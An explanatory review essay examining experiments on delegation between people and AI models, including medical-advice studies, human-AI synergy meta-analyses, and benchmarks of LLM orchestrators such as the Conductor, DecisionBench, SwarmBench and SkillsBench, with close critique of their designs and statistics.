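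The leaders who did well with AI teams were mostly those who did well with human teams. The correlation was 0.81 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.88) after correcting for noise in each leader's scores, and 0.67 without the correction. The researchers then removed the part of the scores that they could predict from the leader's "hard" skills, which were solving a similar puzzle alone, abstract reasoning and typing speed. The correlation fell to 0.69, or 0.52 without the noise correction, so something besides these skills carries over from human teams to AI teams. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and took turns more often with their followers, while the number of words they wrote did not matter. One small difference was that a positive tone went with success in human teams but not in AI teams.

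Not all of this is skill at instructing, because the leaders also combined the clues and made the final decision. A leader who collected every clue but reasoned badly would have scored poorly. Bad leaders typically gave answers close to an even guess across all the options, which suggests that they learned little from their teams, but a leader who had the clues and could not make sense of them might have answered the same way. One way to separate skill at asking from skill at reasoning would be to have the same independent judge answer from the transcript of each conversation. Differences between leaders that remained in the judge's answers would come from what the leaders asked, and the rest from what they did with the replies.

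### Where medical advice gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured results at several points between the delegator and the final answer. Their 1,298 British participants read short stories about a patient at home, such as someone with a sudden severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten stories and agreed on the right level of care, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website.

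Given the full text of the story and the question, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Compared with these participants, people in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

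The drop from about 95% to about 69% happened during the conversation, and missing context explains at least part of it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out necessary information, and in only 7 of those 16 did the person mention further symptoms later. But the workers also made mistakes. Two models added wrong suggestions after giving correct ones, and two others focused on a minor term in the message. In the most worrying pair of conversations, two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A better-informed worker might have done better in most of these conversations, but the transcripts don't show that the delegators caused the whole 26-point loss.

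The further drop, from about 69% to under 34.5%, happened after participants received the advice. They had to find the correct suggestions among mostly wrong ones, since the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selections were barely more accurate than the lists they chose from. Choosing would have been easier if the models had put their best suggestion first and explained why the others were less likely. The scoring also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, with no penalty for wrong ones, which favours the models' longer lists.

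The two losses cannot be added up as shares of the blame, for the same reason that the order mattered in the image experiment. If people had passed on the full story but still used only about half of the relevant suggestions, their success rate would have risen from about 34% to about 48%. If they had instead used every relevant suggestion the models actually made, it would have risen to about 69%. Fixing both would have raised it to 95%, and around 13 points of that gain appear only when both are fixed.

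When choosing care, the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases, while people who used them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Because the models alone did worse on this task, there was less accuracy to lose in the conversation.

The models in this study were available in the second half of 2024, and much stronger ones have since appeared. But more medical knowledge could hardly help with naming conditions, since the older models already reached 95% when given the complete case. A newer model would have to improve the exchange with the person, by asking about symptoms that people leave out or by making the important part of its advice harder to miss. Newer models may well do this, but a test that gives the model the complete case cannot detect it.

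### Simulated patients and supervised students

A cheaper test of the exchange replaces the person with another model. Bean and colleagues told copies of GPT-4o to act as patients without medical knowledge, gave them the same stories and let them consult the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their scores also did not reveal which stories were difficult for people. Simulated and real users' scores on the same story were unrelated for relevant conditions and only weakly related for the level of care.

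One reason is that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of story and model, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people left out different things, asked closed questions ("Could this be related to stress?") and sometimes tested the model by holding information back. The simulation also used only one model and one prompt, and telling GPT-4o that it knows no medicine does not remove what it knows about which symptoms are worth reporting. The study does not test these explanations separately, and with ten stories per model its estimates of the relationship are rough. Still, AI agents were poor stand-ins for human delegators in this study, whereas they stood in well for human workers in the leadership experiment, at least for ranking leaders.

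A trial published a month later appears to contradict the medical result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 German medical students three written cases of joint and immune diseases. Students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it.

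The main difference is that the researchers gave students a standard prompt, told them to enter the complete case, and made anyone who left something out try again. The model also had to return five diagnoses with a probability and a short explanation for each. So the trial removed much of the first loss that Bean and colleagues observed and probably some of the second. Roemer and colleagues make this comparison and warn that results with the standard prompt may overstate what students would achieve on their own. But the two studies also differ in the people, the diseases, the scoring and the control group's skill, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results came from the prompt. An experiment could settle that by randomly assigning members of the public to write freely or to enter the complete case. The students with GPT-4o also worked on each case twice, first without the model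 and then with it, and took 505 seconds on average, compared with 287 for the others.

The students also did better than the model, but by only six answers. Of 102 answers, the students' final diagnosis was correct in 79 and the model's first suggestion in 73 (71.6%). The students rejected a correct suggestion and went wrong 8 times, so they must have reached the right answer 14 times when the model's first suggestion was wrong. A split of 14 to 8 could easily be due to chance.

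Nearly all of those 14 rescues came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually diagnosed a childhood form of arthritis instead and was right only 17.6% of the time. Before consulting it, 73.5% of the students had the correct diagnosis; afterwards only 52.9% did. The model's help raised the students' average over the three cases but hurt them on this one. Two students kept the right answer because they asked the model about the age limit for the childhood disease. Supervising the prompt clearly does not protect people from a wrong answer stated confidently, though who is to blame when a student accepts one is a separate question.

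### The choice of baseline

Whether a person and an AI "work well together" depends on what the researcher compares them with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a gain that Vaccaro and colleagues call "augmentation". They did not on average achieve "synergy", which is a gain over both the person alone and the AI alone, because they did worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

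Both comparisons are possible for the two medical studies, and for two tasks from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example:

| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, conditions | under 34.5% | better than with AI | 94.9% |
| Bean and colleagues, level of care | under 44.2% | no clear difference | 56.3% |
| Roemer and colleagues, diagnosis | 77.5% | 32.4% | 71.6% |
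| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 69% | 55% | 73% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 90% | 81% | 73% |

The hotel review results could be reported as AI making people 14 points better or as people making AI 4 points worse. The baseline of "people without AI" also varies between studies, and in the medical studies it means people with a search engine.

People and AI together did better than either did alone mainly when the person was the stronger partner. The combination then scored 0.46 standard deviations above the better of the two, but when the AI was stronger it scored 0.54 below. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who is better at a task is also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Theory supports the idea that this knowledge is essential. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*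 (2026) cites earlier work proving that a combination generally can't beat the better partner if the rule for combining their answers uses only each one's overall accuracy. In the bird task, a rule based only on the accuracies of 81% and 73% could do no better than follow the person every time. Reaching 90% required knowing which photographs the AI was likely to get right.

The meta-analysis has limited value as evidence about delegation. About 85% of its results came from tasks in which people chose from fixed options, and usually the person and the AI each made a complete decision before the person settled on one. That is closer to taking a second opinion than to writing instructions. Only three of the experiments divided a task into parts and assigned them in advance to the person or the AI, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Results were better for tasks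 in which people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, than for decision tasks, but the 34 results for open-ended tasks did not show a reliable gain on their own. Results also varied enormously between studies, so the average of −0.23 poorly predicts the result for any particular pairing of a person and an AI.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

Averages also don't show whether some people delegate better than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to measure this as a separate ability, using 667 people's answers to reasoning questions with and without AI help. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that someone who happened to get hard questions is not rated as less able.

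In outline, the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) depend on ability minus difficulty:

alone: log-odds = *θ* − *b*

with AI: log-odds = *κ* + *a* − *b*

where *b* is the difficulty of the question, *θ* the person's ability when working alone, *κ* their ability when working with AI, and *a* what the particular AI adds. Suppose two people have the same *θ* of 0 and face a question of difficulty 1. Each has a 27% chance of answering it alone. If *κ* + *a* is 1.5 for one of them and 0.5 for the other, their chances with the AI are 62% and 38%. The extra 24 points come from a difference that no test of either person alone would reveal. The full model is Bayesian, which means that it gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single estimate.

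Riedl and Rosas, who review this work, report that separating *θ* from *κ* improved the model's predictions by about five standard errors, so the two abilities seem to differ. GPT-4o raised people's success by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but under Vaccaro and colleagues' definitions they are augmentation, because they are measured against people working alone.

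The stronger evidence for a joint effect comes from questions that the AI had failed alone. People still improved on those when they used it, so they were not merely copying its answers. But some may have got the right answer from the AI by finding a better way to ask. That would be skilful delegation, but the result would still be within the AI's capability. Some people had also answered incorrectly alone before answering correctly with the AI, and part of that improvement might have come from thinking about the question a second time.

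Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and believes, correlated with how well people worked with AI but not with how well they worked alone. Riedl and Rosas add that people with none of this skill gained nothing from the AI. Their estimate is close to zero, but its interval is wide enough to include a sizeable gain. A short preliminary paper, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (2026), similarly finds that perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity distinguished the people who worked best with AI, while general cognitive ability and the model's benchmark scores did not. These findings are consistent with the success of leaders who asked questions, and with the odd result from the image experiment that people who often used generative AI or wrote computer programs did worse than others. All of these are correlations, and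 none of the studies tested whether training people to take another's perspective improved their results.

Such scores may also change quickly with practice. Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that experiments should build in and test how people learn to work with AI. In the image experiment, people with DALL-E 3 improved by about 0.002 per attempt, or about 0.019 over ten attempts, which is slightly more than the average difference between the two models. People with DALL-E 2 improved about half as fast. By these rough estimates, a study would have found a gap of 0.013 between the models if it measured only the first attempt and 0.022 if it measured only the tenth.

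## Experiments in which one AI instructs others

When the delegator is a language model, researchers can rerun it on the same task, replace it with another model or train it to give better instructions. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a small orchestrator, the Conductor, at the Japanese company Sakana AI. It has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and directs seven workers: GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and four weaker models.

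The Conductor doesn't answer questions itself. It writes a plan of up to five steps and specifies three things for each step:

- the subtask, as an instruction in ordinary language
- the number of the worker that gets it
- an access list, which determines whether the worker can read the earlier instructions and answers (in the main version, all of them or none)

One problem is to count the stretches of a list that contain as many different values as the whole list. The Conductor told Model 2 to find an efficient method and gave it no earlier answers. It then let Model 0 read Model 2's answer and told it to write the method in Python. The last worker's answer is the system's final answer.

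During training, a plan earned 1 if the final answer was correct, 0.5 if it was wrong, and 0 if the software could not read the plan. The Conductor wrote 64 plans for each problem, and training made it more likely to write plans like those that scored above average. This reward doesn't show which part of a plan helped. A clumsy instruction to a well-chosen worker gets the same credit as the choice of worker, and only comparing many plans can separate their effects.

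Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, object to training on this single reward because the same way of splitting a task can succeed when several workers attempt a part and fail when only one does. Their orchestrator therefore splits the task before it learns anything about the workers. It then keeps the split fixed and compares ways of handling each part, such as using one worker, merging several answers or holding a debate. Any difference in the result must then come from the handling or from chance. A separate program chooses the workers, using their results on a fixed set of test problems.

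### GPT-5 against a team that includes GPT-5

The Conductor's system averaged 77.27% across seven benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, compared with 74.78% for GPT-5, its best single worker. It scored 87.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, compared with 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best worker on that test.

The comparison is between GPT-5 alone and a team that includes GPT-5, so it doesn't show that a 7B model beats GPT-5. In the best plans for programming problems, Gemini and Claude worked out the approach and GPT-5 wrote the final code. Sometimes the Conductor had Gemini split the task and direct the other workers, which was the Conductor's own job. On average, GPT-5 did 2.5 points better with the Conductor and six other workers than without them. These averages don't measure how well the 7B model would do alone, but it would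 presumably do far worse.

Some of those 2.5 points don't require an orchestrator. Anyone who knew which worker was best on each benchmark could use it throughout and average about 75.8%. The headline comparison also doesn't control for the number of calls. The Conductor's plans average about three steps, while the single-model scores are the highest that Nielsen and colleagues could obtain or find on public leaderboards.

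The fairer comparisons capped every worker's output at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and set its reasoning to the minimum. Some single models could revise their answer up to five times or write five times as much. Mixture-of-Agents, an older method, asks all seven workers and uses another model call to combine their answers.

| | Average of four benchmarks | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
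|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one answer | 63.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5, five attempts | 64.5 | 57.6 |
| Gemini, one answer | 64.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemini, five times the output | 67.6 | 52.9 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, eight calls | 62.1 | 38.6 |
| Conductor, about three calls | 72.4 | 64.3 |

Extra calls alone don't explain the Conductor's lead here, but the cap makes a large difference. On the programming problems, the Conductor was 6.8 points ahead of GPT-5's single answer with the cap and 1.0 point ahead without it (83.9% against 82.9%). The other workers may have been doing some of the reasoning that the cap prevented GPT-5 from doing. The matched comparisons all used the cap, so it is uncertain whether the Conductor would still lead in a matched comparison without it.

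### Choosing workers and writing their prompts

Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version of the Conductor that chose the workers and their access to earlier answers but wrote no instructions. Every worker received the same prompt, "Solve the user question". This separates writing prompts from the rest of the Conductor's job. Using the capped scores, the gain over the best single worker can be built up in steps:

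| | Average of four benchmarks | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for everything | 64.1 | |
| The best single worker for each benchmark | 68.5 | 4.3 |
| Conductor, same prompt for every worker | 70.5 | 2.0 |
| Conductor, writing its own prompts | 72.4 | 1.9 |

More than half of the gain comes from using the right model for each kind of problem, and less than a quarter from the written prompts. These shares could change if the steps were in a different order, and the second row uses the best worker as chosen with hindsight.

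Nearly all of the benefit from written prompts came from the programming problems, where the score rose from 58.6% to 64.3%. On each of the other three benchmarks it rose by less than a point. The standard error of the 64.3% is 2 points, so the true benefit could be much smaller than 5.7 points. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that programming problems come with many format requirements, whereas a question of a few sentences needs little explanation. This is plausible, and would mean the value of a good prompt depends on the task as much as on the worker.

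A smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to choose each worker about as often as the larger one did, but scored lower on the programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the gap to its prompts. In one mathematics problem, the user asked for only the final result, and the small Conductor passed that instruction on to the first worker, which then left out the reasoning the second worker needed to check. But the two Conductors may also have differed in how many steps they used or which answers each worker could read.

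Another test replaced every worker in the plans with GPT-5. On three benchmarks, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%, the Conductor with only GPT-5 as its workers averaged 69.8%, and the Conductor with its usual workers averaged 72.9%. If orchestration is added first, it contributes 1.2 points and the mixture of workers contributes 3.1. Using the best single worker for each benchmark gives 71.0%, so if the mixture is added first, it contributes 2.4 points and orchestration contributes 1.9. Orchestration therefore accounts for 28% or 43% of the gain, depending on the order.

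### Swapping the orchestrator

To test the delegator's side, Nielsen and colleagues replaced the Conductor with GPT-5 and then with Gemini, using the same planning prompt. They gave both a larger output allowance and as many retries as they needed to produce a readable plan. These are the averages over four benchmarks without the cap:

| Orchestrator | Workers available | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Conductor | all seven | 75.6 |
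| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the three strongest | 71.6 |
| GPT-5 | the three strongest | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 | all seven | 60.0 |
| none (GPT-5 answers alone) | | 72.2 |

GPT-5 did worse as an orchestrator than when it answered alone. On the programming problems, it scored 15 points lower even with the three strongest workers. With all seven available, it would, for example, ask a weak model to check the final answer, which often broke the required format.

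Familiarity with the workers probably explains much of this. The Conductor's prompt identifies the workers by number, so that familiar names don't influence its choice, but it learned during training what each one was good at. GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training, so if they received the same numbered list, they had little information about which worker to choose. The result is good evidence that a strong model can delegate poorly to unfamiliar workers, but much weaker evidence that a trained 7B model is better at splitting tasks or writing prompts.

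A crossed design would help to separate these explanations. On the three benchmarks that both tests share, three of the four pairings have scores:

| | Seven different workers | GPT-5 as every worker |
|---|---|---|
| Conductor | 72.9 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5 as orchestrator | 63.0 | missing |

If every worker were GPT-5, the orchestrator could not pick a bad one. A score near 70% in the missing cell would suggest that GPT-5 was weak as an orchestrator because it chose the wrong workers. If the score stayed near 63%, the more likely causes would be how GPT-5 split the tasks and wrote the prompts.

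Wu and Lu report the opposite swap, in which the planner stayed the same and remained effective with an entirely new set of workers, without retraining. The planner isn't told the workers' identities. For each subtask, it receives only six numbers about the group, such as how well the best worker did on similar test problems. A planner like this suits a crossed design because replacing a worker doesn't require training a new planner.

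### When delegating is optional

Unlike the Conductor, which has to delegate every task, the orchestrator in *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can do the work itself or delegate. Eleven models from seven companies took turns as orchestrator, with the other ten available as workers. Each model attempted 425 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 task instances. The tasks came from GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools), τ-bench (customer-service conversations governed by company rules) and BFCL (jobs that require a series of correct software commands). Each worker saw only its own standing instructions and the subtask the orchestrator wrote.

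In the baseline condition, the orchestrator knew only the workers' names. Three conditions added descriptions of the workers' strengths to its prompt and let it look up fuller profiles. The fifth let it look up profiles but put no descriptions in the prompt. None of the four changed average success by more than about one percentage point, and chance could explain all of these differences. The share of delegations that went to the best-suited worker varied much more:

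| What the orchestrator knew about the workers | Share sent to the best-suited worker | Delegations scored |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 339 |
| Public claims, in the prompt | 7.5% | 227 |
| Test statistics, in the prompt | 20.8% | 250 |
| AI judges' summaries, in the prompt | 15.5% | 233 |
| Test statistics, on request only | 29.5% | 122 |

Gao, Wang and colleagues calculated the share as follows:

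1. They set aside about a fifth of the tasks and had every model attempt them.
2. A program labelled each step of a run with at most one of seven skills, using fixed rules. For example, a step that used a calculator counted as numerical computation. This gave each model a pass rate for each skill.
3. For each delegation in the main experiment, they found the most common skill among the orchestrator's steps up to that point. The delegation counted as well directed if it went to the worker with the highest pass rate for that skill.

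Picking one of the ten workers at random would give about 10%.

This is a rough measure of good delegation, because it grades the orchestrator's choice of worker by the orchestrator's own earlier steps rather than by the task it delegated. For example, an orchestrator that searched the web and then delegated a calculation would get credit for choosing the best searcher. Excluding the baseline, 83% of the scored delegations were labeled as ordinary tool use, the label the rules assign when a tool call fits nothing more specific. The number of scored delegations is also only about a third of what the reported rates imply, perhaps because an orchestrator that delegates immediately has no earlier steps to label.

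The rise from 14.2% to 29.5% has two possible causes. Orchestrators in the fifth condition could look up profiles, but they also received a paragraph of advice on when to delegate, which the baseline lacked. A cleaner comparison is between orchestrators that could request test statistics and those that had the same statistics in their prompt, since both groups received the advice and could look up profiles. The difference between these groups is 8.7 points, with a margin of error of about 9.5 points even if every delegation is independent. Gao, Wang and colleagues recommend giving this information through a tool instead of the prompt. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the doubling suggests.

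### How rare delegation hides an effect

Delegation was too rare for better choices to affect the average much. Baseline orchestrators delegated 0.41 times per task on GAIA, 0.17 times on BFCL and 0.02 times on τ-bench. In the condition with the 29.5% share, the rate over all tasks was only about 0.08. Suppose the best-suited worker succeeds 30 points more often than the worker the orchestrator would otherwise have chosen. Raising the share by 15 points would then increase overall success by

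0.08 × 0.153 × 30 ≈ 0.4 points

The 95% interval for this condition's effect runs from −1.4 to +1.7 points, so the experiment could not detect a benefit of that size. The flat average is weak evidence about whether choosing the right worker matters when a model delegates. The orchestrators in this condition also delegated less than half as often as in the baseline, so they may have chosen better partly because they delegated only in clearer cases.

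Models also differed in ways the average does not show. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40.6% to 57.1% on GAIA when it could request test statistics about the workers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse in all four conditions with information about the workers. Gao, Wang and colleagues found that making test statistics available on request had a reliable effect in 6 of the 33 pairings of model and task set, positive in four and negative in two, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

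They also estimated how much perfect delegation could add. For each baseline task, they assumed that the orchestrator gave the whole task to the worker best at the task's main skill, and that this worker succeeded as often as it had on the set-aside tasks. The resulting ceilings are 67.5% on GAIA, 84.8% on τ-bench and 84.9% on BFCL, or 27, 15 and 31 points above the actual scores.

This ceiling is optimistic. It assumes that the worker receives all the information it needs, although in the experiment the worker would see only the orchestrator's message. It also assumes that the new tasks are no harder than the old ones, and it leaves out the cost of planning and of using the answer. Choosing the highest of several uncertain pass rates also tends to pick a worker that scored well by luck. However, the ceiling could be too low in one respect, because an orchestrator might do better by sending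 different parts of a task to different workers.

Gao, Wang and colleagues calculate that if workers lost 30% of their success rate to missing context, the ceiling would still be 6 to 19 points above the actual scores. Their stated definition seems to give a less favourable result. Cutting each ceiling by 30% leaves a gap of about 7 points on GAIA and 6 on BFCL, and puts the τ-bench ceiling below the orchestrators' actual score. The published calculation evidently doesn't apply the loss to every task.

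Much of the ceiling reflects how strong the workers are rather than the value of delegating well. MiniMax-M2.5, a weak model, could rise from 17% to 80% on GAIA by handing every task to a stronger model, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, already at 93%, had almost nothing to gain. A company could get much of the same benefit by replacing the weak model.

### Scoring the orchestrator's decisions

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators that had to delegate, because they could not use tools or answer the task themselves. Each directed workers from the same pool of six models on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. Average scores ranged from 50.5% for GPT-5.4 to 25.2% for Qwen3-30B. Because the worker pool was the same, the 25-point range comes from the orchestrators, including which workers they chose and how well their instructions suited those workers.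 Testing the orchestrators with a second pool could show whether the same ones still did best.

Information about workers seems more useful when the orchestrator has to delegate. Gao, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 advice drawn from its earlier runs, including notes on each worker's strengths. Without those notes, its average score over four tasks fell by 2.5 points. The estimate is rough because each task had only 50 examples, but it is consistent with the idea that DecisionBench found no effect on success partly because its models delegated so little.

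Claude Haiku 4.5, which served as both an orchestrator and a worker, averaged 33.1% when it directed others and 23.8% alone. Some of this gain came from spending more. On long-text writing, Haiku scored 26.2% alone, 31.3% when it could spend as much on revising its own work as the team cost, and 40.5% as an orchestrator. Access to other models may also have helped, since GPT-5-mini, another worker, scored 33.4% alone.

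SwarmBench also tries to identify which part of the orchestrator's job went wrong. Another language model reads the record of each run and gives separate scores from 0 to 100 for splitting the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. Combining got the lowest scores overall, especially for weaker orchestrators. GPT-5.4 was the strongest and most consistent orchestrator, while Qwen3.5-397B was better at splitting and delegating than at combining. The weakest step depended on the task. It was splitting in mathematics, and combining when the orchestrator had to assemble a long article or a table of search results.

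One human annotator scored a sample of the runs, and these scores correlated with the judge's at 0.73 to 0.79. That is reasonable agreement for comparing groups of runs, but about 40% to 50% of the variation in either set of scores is unexplained by the other. Two human annotators might have disagreed with each other about as much.

Agreement with a person also doesn't show that the judge has found the cause of a failure. The judge is told to reward specific roles, clear subtasks and waiting for the workers' answers, so an orchestrator that succeeds with one short instruction could get a low score. Its instructions also describe splitting and combining as implicit reasoning, so the judge has to infer them from other behaviour. A low score for combining could result from poor worker answers that even a good orchestrator could not have repaired. A better test of combining would give several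 orchestrators the same set of worker answers and compare their final results.

### Hints in the instructions

If an orchestrator solves the problem itself and puts the answer in the prompt, a correct result is evidence of neither the orchestrator's skill at delegating nor the worker's ability. Gao, Jin and colleagues try to prevent this by hiding part of the task from the orchestrator and stopping it from answering.

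This precaution is probably less effective in mathematics, where the orchestrator sees more of the task than in most other categories. GPT-5.4 scored 83% in mathematics with workers that scored between 10% and 32% alone. Qwen3-30B, which had the worst average of the ten orchestrators, came third in mathematics with 69%. The orchestrators could have achieved these results by splitting the problems well, or by solving the problems themselves and passing on the answers.

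A bare instruction provides a baseline for detecting such hints. In the Conductor experiment, "Solve the user question" added no information, so any improvement over it had to come from what the Conductor wrote. That improvement could still reflect partial answers as well as clear instructions. To separate the two, an evaluator could give the orchestrator's prompt to a worker far too weak to solve the problem on its own. If this worker also succeeds, the prompt probably contained most of the answer. The Conductor is less likely to supply answers because it is a much weaker model than its best workers.

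Testers can also give hints to the orchestrator. If they explain how to split a certain kind of task and which worker to use, a good result partly measures their advice. A bare prompt, such as the list of names in the DecisionBench baseline, removes that help, but the result is then only a lower bound on how well the orchestrator can delegate.

The Conductor received help of this kind, as its prompt included four examples of successful plans that Nielsen and colleagues had selected from earlier training runs. When they trained it without examples, its programming score was 54.9% instead of 64.3%, a larger drop than when it could not write prompts for its workers. Its score was also lower, at 58.3%, when the examples came from the same kinds of problem as the training set rather than from other kinds. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that the Conductor repeated the familiar plans instead of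 looking for better ones.

### What changes between one agent and the next

Splitting a task among more workers creates more points at which information can be lost or errors can spread. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had agents work out value-added tax on sales, many of them across borders. This requires five decisions: the type of goods, the country whose rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller. To isolate the effect of splitting the task, he changed only how many of these decisions each worker made and kept the model, tools, decisions and orchestrator the same.

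One worker making all five decisions was right in 72% of runs, and five workers making one decision each were right in 77%. Two intermediate arrangements each reached 83%. With only 40 cases, each run five times, their lead over the five-worker arrangement did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance. A single agent without an orchestrator, given the same number of tokens, scored 6.5 points below one of the intermediate arrangements, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

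The location of the errors is more informative. The single worker tended to go wrong first when deciding which country's rules applied. With five workers, the first error tended to come in the final decision, which depends on all the earlier ones. This is consistent with information being lost before it reached the last worker, though that decision may also just be hard to make in isolation.

Santos also inserted a false record in the correct format into some runs. The false record reduced accuracy in every arrangement, and most when many workers shared the task. Delays and tool failures did much less harm. The workers evidently tended to accept a plausible record from earlier in the chain. The test measures the harm from false information, not missing information.

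A researcher could measure the loss from a handoff by giving a worker the same subtask twice, once with only the orchestrator's message and once with everything the orchestrator knew. Bean and colleagues made a similar comparison for human delegators by giving the models the full medical cases. Gao, Wang and colleagues assume various losses for AI delegators in their ceiling calculation but do not measure them this way.

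Even this comparison could mislead, because more context sometimes makes a worker's answer worse. Mixture-of-Agents passes all seven workers' answers to a final model, but it scored 38.6% on the programming problems, compared with 57.5% for GPT-5 alone. Nielsen and colleagues found that wrong answers from the weaker workers often misled the final model. A third run could therefore add only the relevant facts that the orchestrator left out. If the worker succeeds with those facts but fails with the full record, the orchestrator was right to shorten the context but left out facts the worker needed.

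## Benchmark runs that change only what surrounds the model

The people who set up a benchmark also act as delegators. They word the task, choose what the model can read and choose its harness. If they rerun the same model on the same tasks and change only one of these, the difference in score measures the effect of that change, give or take random variation.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure the value of written guidance that developers call skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for one class of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material, and the agent decides whether to open it. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, and automatic tests determine whether each attempt passes. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, and gave each configuration three attempts at every task with skills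 and three without. The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with skills curated by people. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

Guidance improved the models' scores unevenly enough to change which one scored higher. Without guidance, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 8.4 points ahead of GLM 5.1 in the same harness; with guidance, it was 10.2 points behind.

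On three configurations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own guidance first and then solve the task with only that.

| | No guidance | Curated guidance | Self-written guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

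Li and colleagues read the records of these runs and found three reasons for the losses. Some of the guidance the models wrote was confidently wrong, the agent never opened some of it, and in some cases writing it used up effort that the agent would otherwise have spent on the task.

The 16.6-point average gain from curated guidance is probably larger than it would be on arbitrary tasks, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which guidance made no measurable difference. Two follow-up studies used 84 and 83 tasks instead of 87, so their scores are best compared within each study.

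### When agents have to find the guidance

In the first of these follow-ups, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made the guidance progressively harder to use. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Curated guidance, with an order to open all of it | 55.4% |
| Curated guidance, to open or ignore | 51.2% |
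| Curated guidance mixed with distracting guidance | 43.5% |
| A search tool and 34,000 skills, including the curated ones | 40.1% |
| A search tool and 34,000 skills, without the curated ones | 38.4% |
| No guidance | 35.4% |

With the same model and tasks, the gain over no guidance fell from 20.0 points to 3.0. Part of the loss came from the agent choosing not to open all the curated guidance. When free to ignore it, the agent opened all of it in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when distracting guidance was also present. But Kimi K2.5 did no better when ordered to open everything (38.5%) than when free to choose (38.9%), so failing to open the guidance is not always the problem.

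Liu and colleagues object that the curated guidance nearly spells out the solutions. In one task, the agent must find the days on which certain measuring stations recorded flooding. The guidance explains how to download the water levels, gives the web address of the flood thresholds and includes code for counting the flood days. Li and colleagues screen guidance for leaks and reject any that contains a task's file names, expected outputs or exact commands. The flood guidance could pass such a screen and still supply much of the agent's plan, much as a delegator would by telling a coding worker which line the bug is on.

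In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let a model improve guidance by trial and error. An agent runs the task with the current guidance, reads the record to see what went wrong, and drafts one or two revisions. It tests them, sends them to a separate reviewer and decides which version to continue with, with a limit of four drafts. As the worker, GPT-6 Luna scored 60.7% on 83 SkillsBench tasks with the resulting guidance, 56.4% with curated guidance, and 54.5% with guidance from SkillEvolver, an earlier automatic method.

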